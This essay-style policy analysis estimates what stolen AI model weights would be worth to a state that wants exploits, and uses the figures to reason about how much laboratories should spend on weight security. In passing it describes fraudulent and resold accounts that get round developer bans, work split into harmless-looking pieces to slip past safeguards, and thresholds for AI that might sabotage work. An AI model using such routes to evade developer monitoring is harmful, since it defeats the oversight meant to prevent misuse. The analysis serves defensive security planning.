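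An exploit's value to a state also depends on how many targets the state can use it against. A $100,000 exploit used to enter 200 networks would cost $500 per network, while a $6 million iPhone chain used on 50 phones would cost $120,000 per phone. These numbers of targets are invented, and a state that attacked 200 networks would run a high risk of discovery, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the numbers were far off.

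TrendAI also compares broker prices with prizes at its own Pwn2Own contests. Brokers offer 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit chain but only two to five times the prize for a small-office router. This is weaker support than the Ivanti case because it compares two kinds of buyer, and neither price measures the value of access. The contests also left out the Cisco and Fortinet devices that large organisations use. The low prices may mean that edge devices are easier to break into, so sellers compete and buyers keep most of the benefit.

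If an edge-device exploit would bring a state $10 million worth of intelligence but costs $100,000 from a broker, a model that writes the same exploit saves the state at most $100,000, because the state could have bought the exploit and gotten the same intelligence. The model is worth more than this saving only if it supplies exploits that the state couldn't have bought, or couldn't have bought in time.

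### Benefits that have no market price

Speed is one such benefit. Suppose hostages are being held in a building with an unusual make of security camera, and the state has no exploit for it. According to d'Antoine, buyers generally don't specify which exploits they want. If nobody has a suitable one in stock, human researchers might need months to write it. A model might manage it in days, as XBOW did with Chrome. Brokers' price lists don't include guaranteed delivery within a week, so they don't show what that guarantee would be worth.

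A state that writes its own exploits also avoids revealing its interests to suppliers. A broker who sells a government an exploit for a particular phone learns something about whom the government wants to watch. Foreign governments target suppliers too. DeSombre Bernsen reports that North Korea has been trying to steal tools from vulnerability researchers since 2022, and that foreign intelligence officers approach researchers at conferences while pretending to work for the United States or its close allies.

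This secrecy is worth more to a state that holds the weights than to one that uses the developer's service, because the developer can read its customers' queries. Even an exploit seller that promises to keep quiet knows what it sold, so exploit prices leave out the value of having no supplier.

A state may also gain by keeping exploits from its rivals. DeSombre Bernsen argues that since 2016 China has drawn exploits from East Asia towards its own military and intelligence services, partly so that the United States can't buy them. Buyers pay extra for exclusive rights to an exploit, but the price doesn't include the value of the operations a rival can no longer carry out, which only the rival knows.

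Stealing a model's weights does little to deny a rival anything, because the developer keeps the original. A state could use its copy to find and repair flaws in its own systems, which would make rivals' exploits for those flaws useless there. But it could do much of that work with an open-weight model or a lawful account with the developer.

Wartime use could outweigh every other benefit. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a war in which access to the enemy's systems would be worth $1 billion. That access is worth an average of $20 million a year, more than the $14 million the state would save on replacements. The 2 percent and the $1 billion are both invented, and no sale could be used to check them. Governments buy mostly in peacetime, and a supplier in another country might refuse to sell once a war began.

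The model accounts for only part of that $20 million. If the state's existing exploits and agents would provide the same access nine times out of ten, the model adds $2 million a year. The same correction applies to speed and secrecy, and is often large because states have many alternatives.

### Other ways to reach the same targets

Stolen passwords are often the cheapest way into a system. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, found that attackers first got in with stolen or misused login details in 22 percent of cases, by exploiting a flaw in 20 percent and through phishing in 16 percent. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found exploits in 33 percent of its cases and stolen login details in 16 percent. The two surveys cover different victims, but in both, many attackers got in without an exploit.

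Those figures are a poor guide to the hardest targets. A general who uses a well-protected phone and ignores suspicious messages may be reachable only with an exploit chain, and successful spying of that kind rarely appears in breach surveys. A state can sometimes spy on such a target without an exploit chain, by recruiting the target's assistant or breaking into a supplier's software. *What Is a Bug Worth?* lists both among the substitutes for a zero-day.

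N-days, which are flaws that are already public, are another substitute for zero-days. Ivanti patched a serious flaw in Connect Secure in February 2025, and a group that analysts call UNC5221 began to exploit it about a month later, according to TrendAI. The security company VulnCheck found 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. For 71 percent of them, that evidence came after the day the flaw was listed in the standard public catalogue.

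Speed is also becoming more important. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Mandiant estimate that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days, or a week before the patch. The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after disclosure, because a few zero-days used long before disclosure can pull it down.

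When a state has to write its own exploits, it can download an open-weight model or use a commercial service. XBOW built its Chrome chain without OpenAI's weights. A service may refuse requests or close an account, but criminals sell ways to get around account closures. Google's researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a new account at no extra charge if the developer bans the first one.

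The developer's safeguards and monitoring still apply to fraudulent accounts, so these accounts suit work that looks harmless or can be split into small pieces. State groups from China, North Korea and Russia already use AI to look for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

A state with a strong AI industry can also train its own model, or train an open-weight model further on its own exploits. DeSombre Bernsen finds that China's hacking industry already has close ties to its AI institutions. Training a model costs more than successfully stealing one, but it leaves the state with the staff and knowledge to build the next model.

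Suppose, in another invented example, that passwords and N-days are enough for 18 of a state's 30 platforms, and that open-weight models and commercial accounts can supply exploits for 8 more. The weights then matter for only 4 platforms. At $467,000 per platform, the state saves about $1.9 million a year instead of $14 million.

| Substitute | What it lacks compared with stolen weights |
|---|---|
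| Stolen passwords | Access to targets with strong login protection, and often to phones |
| N-days | Access to systems that receive updates quickly |
| Open-weight models | The newest abilities, for about four to seven months |
| Fraudulent accounts | Secrecy from the developer, freedom from safeguards, certainty of access |
| The state's own model | Availability now, if its researchers are behind the leading laboratories |

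### How much of the output a state could use

Only a state that can carry out attacks can use the remaining benefit. In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published material from the computer of a working state hacker. *Phrack* attributed the computer to a North Korean group, but TrendAI thinks its owner was more likely working in China's interest. Exploit tools were a small part of its contents. The hacker also had custom malware, several systems for sending commands to infected machines, software for testing whether security products would detect an attack, and phishing tools designed to target South Koreans.

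The hacker had also collected data on South Korean organisations and searched for Ivanti devices there and Fortinet devices in Taiwan. A model can't learn all of this by reading source code. Someone has to find out which official uses which phone, where an agency keeps its files and which of those files matter. Once the attack succeeds, someone who knows the language and subject has to read the stolen data.

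AI can help with some of this work. The same hacker used AI tools to translate programs between programming languages and to review code. Models can also summarise stolen documents. A state could therefore use more exploits as models improve, but it would still need secure servers, people who can judge the risk of an operation and officials willing to approve it.

Suppose each team of operators can carry out ten operations a year, and one exploit can serve ten operations before the state replaces it. A state with 20 teams can use 20 exploits a year, and one with two teams can use two. If a model writes 1,000 exploits, neither state needs more than a small fraction of them, even if it keeps a few spares. The larger state would gain more from training another team than from another hundred exploits. These rates are invented, and a state that needed a separate exploit for every kind of device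 would use more.

Official caution also limits the use of exploits. DeSombre Bernsen finds that American agencies demand very high accuracy, trust and stealth, while China contracts out its operations. If both countries had the same model, American agencies might reject exploits that Chinese contractors would use within days.

A model's weights could be worth most to a state with many experienced operators but few legal ways to buy exploits. A small state without operators might do better to buy a complete service from a company such as Paragon. The United States might gain less from the weights because it already has skilled exploit writers, large suppliers and lawful access to leading American models.

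*Confirmed Historical Prices* found no confirmed exploit purchase by North Korea, and Microsoft and Google believe that its hackers developed a Chrome and Windows chain themselves in 2024. If we valued a model only by the exploit purchases it would replace, it would be worth close to nothing to North Korea. Yet North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. If better exploits raised that total by 1 percent, North Korea would gain about $20 million a year.

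## Using the estimate to set security for model weights

A laboratory can nearly always make its weights harder to steal by spending more or by restricting its own researchers, so it needs a way to decide how much protection is enough. The model's value to a thief is a starting point, because a thief who only wants money won't spend more on the theft than the weights are worth. But the two totals calculated earlier, $14 million and $2 billion, would justify very different levels of protection, and neither includes the harm a theft would do to the laboratory or the public.

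### When theft pays

Let *V* be the value of the weights to the thief, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *C* its cost and *F* the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the consequences. A thief who cares only about money will try if:

*p* × *V* > *C* + *F*

Suppose an operation to steal a model's weights costs $10 million, has a 50 percent chance of success and carries no penalty. It breaks even if the model is worth $20 million. If the model is worth $14 million, the attempt brings in $7 million on average, for a net loss of $3 million. If the model is worth $2 billion, the average net gain is $990 million.

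The next table shows the most a thief could spend on an attempt and still break even on average. The $1.9 million value is the yearly saving that remains after accounting for other ways to reach the same targets.

| Value to the thief | 10% chance of success | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 million | $190,000 | $950,000 | $1.7 million |
| $14 million | $1.4 million | $7 million | $12.6 million |
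| $2 billion | $200 million | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The laboratory would have to cut the chance of success below 0.5 percent to deter a $10 million attempt to steal a model worth $2 billion, but only below 71 percent if the model were worth $14 million.

The result for the $14 million model could easily change. That figure is a full year's saving before running costs, and a model with a six-month lead is worth only about $6.7 million. But a state already employs hackers and owns servers. If $8 million of the $10 million cost is wages and equipment it would pay for anyway, the attempt adds only $2 million to its spending, which a $14 million model would repay. A thief who stayed hidden in the laboratory's network could also copy each new model. After 18 months, the state would have saved about $21 million, and a 50 percent chance of that is worth slightly more than the $10 million cost.

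Penalties help the laboratory by raising the value the weights must have for theft to be worthwhile. If investigators had a 30 percent chance of identifying the thief, and sanctions would then cost it $20 million, the expected penalty would be $6 million and the break-even value would rise from $20 million to $32 million. A failed break-in can also expose the exploits the thief used, so the expected cost of an attempt should include replacing them.

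### Attackers and security levels

The usual way to grade the protection of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which ones each class of attacker could use, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources. They then defined five security levels and suggested measures for reaching each one.

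Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the AI lab's safety policy, uses these levels and adds level 2+ to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The example measures below come from the framework, except those for level 5, which come from the RAND report.

| Level | Examples of protection |
|---|---|
| 2+ | Background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, simulated attacks, round-the-clock incident response |
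| 3 | Controls that stop one person from reaching the weights alone, hardened infrastructure, barriers to copying data out |
| 4 | Isolation of the weights, stronger data-centre security, fewer points to attack |
| 5 | A completely isolated network with strict limits on outside connections |

Nevo and colleagues offered their measures as a guide and described them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", in a passage that Google DeepMind quotes.

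The thief's test estimates whether an attacker would want to steal a model, and a security level describes what it would take to stop one who tries. A laboratory could use the test to decide which attackers to prepare for and then choose the matching level. If a theft has a 50 percent chance of success, a model worth $14 million would attract operations costing up to $7 million, which a rich criminal group might afford. A model worth $2 billion would attract operations costing up to $1 billion, which only a state could run. The lower estimate might therefore lead a laboratory to choose level 2+ or 3, and the higher one level 5.

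According to the RAND report, laboratories in 2024 could not yet protect weights robustly against state attackers and would need help from national security agencies to do so. A laboratory that accepted the $2 billion figure would therefore be aiming for protection it could not achieve on its own.

Later work builds on the 2024 levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a detailed standard for the top level. It defines that level as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach that level.

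Another extension covers the research ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal these ideas and proposes five levels of protection, each matched to a level of attacker. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A state that couldn't get past level 5 protection for the weights might instead recruit a researcher and use that person's knowledge to improve its own models.

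### How much the laboratory should spend

A laboratory that knows which attackers it faces still has to set a budget. The best-known model for this comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm has information whose theft would cost it *L*. Without further spending, the chance of theft is *v*, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* on security, the chance falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm's net benefit is:

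(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that more security spending always lowers the chance of a breach, but that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. In their model, a firm makes a single decision and cares only about the average result. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

For two broad classes of the function *S*, they proved that the best level of spending never exceeds *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. That is about 37 percent of the expected loss. A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose the chance of theft falls exponentially with spending, so that it equals *v* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best budget is then:

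*z* = ln(*kvL*) / *k*

As a share of the expected loss, this spending is ln(*x*) / *x*, where *x* = *kvL*. The share reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* equals *e*. It falls if security is less effective, because each dollar prevents less loss, and also if security is more effective, because the firm can get the protection it needs for less.

In an invented example, theft of the weights would cost a laboratory $500 million, and the chance of theft during the model's useful life is 20 percent. The expected loss is $100 million, so the laboratory should never spend more than about $37 million. If every $20 million spent halves the chance of theft, the best budget is $36 million, which lowers the chance to 5.8 percent.

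The 37 percent is an upper limit, and the right budget may be far lower. If halving the chance of theft cost more than about $69 million, the laboratory in this example should spend nothing extra. Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not necessarily give priority to its most vulnerable information, because that may be the most expensive to protect. A laboratory that followed this advice could decide that it couldn't stop a top state attacker and prepare only for weaker ones. That might be sensible for the company, but it would leave the public exposed to theft by the most capable attackers.

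The laboratory also has little basis for estimating *v*. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. Suppose that record covered five laboratories for three years each, and that every theft would have become public. Even if the yearly chance of theft at each laboratory were as high as 18 percent, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no thefts. A state that stole weights to spy with them would also try to keep the theft secret.

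### Where the 37 percent limit fails

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many other functions. But the limit can fail if extra spending doesn't bring steadily diminishing returns.

Protection for weights may be different, because a thief needs only one open route. Closing 37 of the 38 routes that Nevo and colleagues identified could achieve little against an attacker able to use the last one. Suppose the expected loss is again $100 million, and a complete set of defences costs $80 million but does nothing until it is finished. The laboratory gains $20 million by buying the whole set, so it should spend 80 percent of the expected loss. If the set cost $99 million, the laboratory should spend 99 percent.

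The limit can also fail because attackers react to security. In Gordon and Loeb's model the threat stays the same whatever the firm does, but a thief who compares costs with gains may give up or try harder. When the attacker can respond, the best budget can be well above the optimum in the original model, and a slight change in the initial chance of a breach can make it jump.

The thief's test shows how such a jump can happen. If a $10 million attempt to steal a $14 million model has an 80 percent chance of success, its expected return is $11.2 million, which is more than it costs. If better security cuts the chance to 70 percent, the expected return falls to $9.8 million, which is less than it costs. A thief motivated only by profit would then not try, so cutting the chance of success by one-eighth would remove the entire risk from that thief. The laboratory might reasonably spend a large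 share of its expected loss to push the chance below the break-even point, and very little to reduce it further.

### Three different sums

*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit that *L* in that model is what the firm itself would lose. An estimate based on exploit prices measures what the thief would gain. Neither figure includes the harm to the public, which is a third sum. It covers people and organisations outside the laboratory that someone might attack with the stolen model, such as a hospital that loses its patient records.

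The budget can change greatly depending on which sum is used. As in the earlier example, the table assumes a 20 percent chance of theft that halves with every $20 million spent on security. The figures for the laboratory's loss and the total harm are invented.

| What *L* includes | *L* | Expected loss | Best budget | Chance of theft after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's gain, low estimate | $14 million | $2.8 million | Nothing | 20% |
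| Thief's gain, high estimate | $2 billion | $400 million | $76 million | 1.4% |
| Laboratory's own loss | $500 million | $100 million | $36 million | 5.8% |
| All harm, including the laboratory's | $10 billion | $2 billion | $122 million | 0.3% |

A laboratory that based its security decision on the thief's $14 million gain, rather than its own $500 million loss from a theft, would buy no extra protection. In the Williams case, the employer lost nearly 27 times what the thief received.

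A laboratory that considered only its own loss would spend $86 million less than the total harm justifies. Spending the additional money would mainly benefit people outside the laboratory, so it would get little in return. A government can close this gap by requiring a level of security, by making laboratories liable for harm after a theft, or by paying for some of the protection. RAND researchers have studied how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards. They concluded that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance.

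One laboratory's security spending may also do little for the public if others don't match it. If two laboratories have equally good models, a state can steal from whichever has weaker security. The better-protected laboratory avoids a loss, but the state still gets a model and its victims suffer the same attacks. Google DeepMind similarly thinks its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

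### What an exploit valuation leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of what a model's exploits are worth would cover only part of what a thief gets. The same weights may also help design weapons, run influence campaigns or speed up AI research. Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ security for a model that could greatly assist cyber attacks, level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any of its own teams working on AI capabilities. It reasons that a thief with a model in this last group and enough computing power could quickly develop much more dangerous ones. Such a model would need level 4 security regardless of what its exploits were worth.

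A theft is also permanent. The owner of a stolen password can change it, but a laboratory can't recall a stolen copy of its weights or restore the safeguards that the thief removes. The stolen model may become more useful as people learn to give it better tools and instructions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 therefore treats a test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later do with it.

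Because a theft is permanent, protection has to be in place before anyone knows what the model is worth. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its coming model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then strengthened protection of the weights and paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. The weights already existed by then, so neither step would have helped if a thief had copied them a week earlier.

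A state may steal weights even when the theft fails the thief's test. A government might order a theft because it fears falling behind a rival, or because a minister wants the country to have the best model. Military planners may also budget far more than the formula's estimate for access they must always have, as in the Marine Corps plan. A state may also forgo a profitable theft to avoid a diplomatic crisis. The formula could include these motives in *V* or *F*, but nobody outside the government concerned could say how much they were worth.

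Finally, an average doesn't distinguish between small, frequent losses and rare disasters. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 million and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected cost of $10 million. A large laboratory could absorb the smaller loss, but the larger one might bankrupt it and leave most victims without compensation. OpenAI avoids this problem by defining systemic risk by the size of a single incident, including risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

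### Why a rough estimate can still help

Despite these limits, even the low estimate can show that a laboratory's security is too weak. Suppose a laboratory hires a team to attack its systems, and the team reaches the weights on a budget of $100,000. If a real attacker with the same budget had a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt would be profitable on average for any model worth more than $200,000, which is far below even the $1.9 million estimate. The laboratory would have reason to improve its security whichever estimate was right.

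This reasoning can support adding protection, but it can't show that the weights are safe. If the team failed after spending $10 million, the low estimate would suggest that stealing the weights would cost more than they were worth. But the thief might value them for other reasons, and the laboratory's own loss from a theft might justify more protection anyway.

A rough figure can also help a laboratory rank its models. Many of the errors, such as those in the price of an exploit or the number of platforms a state needs, affect every model in the same way and so don't change the order. An older model that open-weight models have overtaken is worth almost nothing to a thief who wants exploits, while the newest model might be worth millions. If a laboratory has only enough secure hardware for one of them, then based on the estimate, it should secure the newer one. That would be the wrong choice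 if the older model had a dangerous ability in biology that the newer one lacked.

Errors in the loss also have a limited effect on the budget. In the earlier example, where every $20 million halves the chance of theft, a tenfold increase in the loss adds about $66 million to the best budget, whether the loss rises from $500 million to $5 billion or from $5 billion to $50 billion. This holds only while each additional $20 million still halves the chance of theft, and against a state with the best hackers in the world, it might not reduce that chance at all.

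### How laboratories set weight security

In their 2026 frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than from the model's monetary value when they set weight security. Google DeepMind and Anthropic then use RAND's security levels to describe how strong the protection should be. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and measures to protect weights in eleven.

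Google DeepMind comes closest to weighing the benefits of security against its drawbacks. Its cyber threshold applies to a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It recommends securing such a model at level 2+. That level is not meant to stop a leading state, although Google DeepMind accepts that the model "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It argues that defenders could respond to a theft by automating their own security and that society would adapt, so higher levels, with their drawbacks for innovation, "are likely not warranted".

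That argument depends on how quickly defenders can act. The surge in Chrome repairs supports it, but d'Antoine doubts that patching can keep up with discovery. Google DeepMind gives no figures for the harm that would remain or for what higher security would cost, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

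Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security if other public models have similar abilities and less protection. The thief's test supports this for exploits, because a state has little reason to steal a model if it can download one with similar abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has no separate threshold for cyber ability, although the company makes some of the strongest exploit-writing models. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. For models that could automate research or help develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it can't commit to doing so alone. The level of security required would depend on the most capable plausible attackers not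 bound by similar rules.

Anthropic's promises about its own security are less specific. It will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections and pay for ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. One reason was that its concern was a biological threat in which many people use a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That reasoning doesn't apply to espionage, where a single insider can do the damage by copying the weights for one intelligence service.

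OpenAI ties protection to cyber ability most directly. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. A model can reach that threshold in cyber by developing working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical abilities when it adopted the framework. A lower threshold, High, already triggered security controls.

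*Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's steps in August included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", but it did not name a RAND level or the class of attacker those protections should stop. OpenAI's governance framework describes a "risk-based approach" to allocating security resources. The framework's $1 billion figure helps define which risks count as severe, but it doesn't determine how much OpenAI spends to prevent them.

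OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in part of the company's training. Monitoring its models uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Most of these measures aim to stop OpenAI's own models from attacking other systems, so they are only a rough guide to what protecting weights would require. But they show that a security budget in dollars leaves out lost time. For a laboratory with a six-month lead over open-weight models, a two-week delay uses up about 8 percent of that lead.
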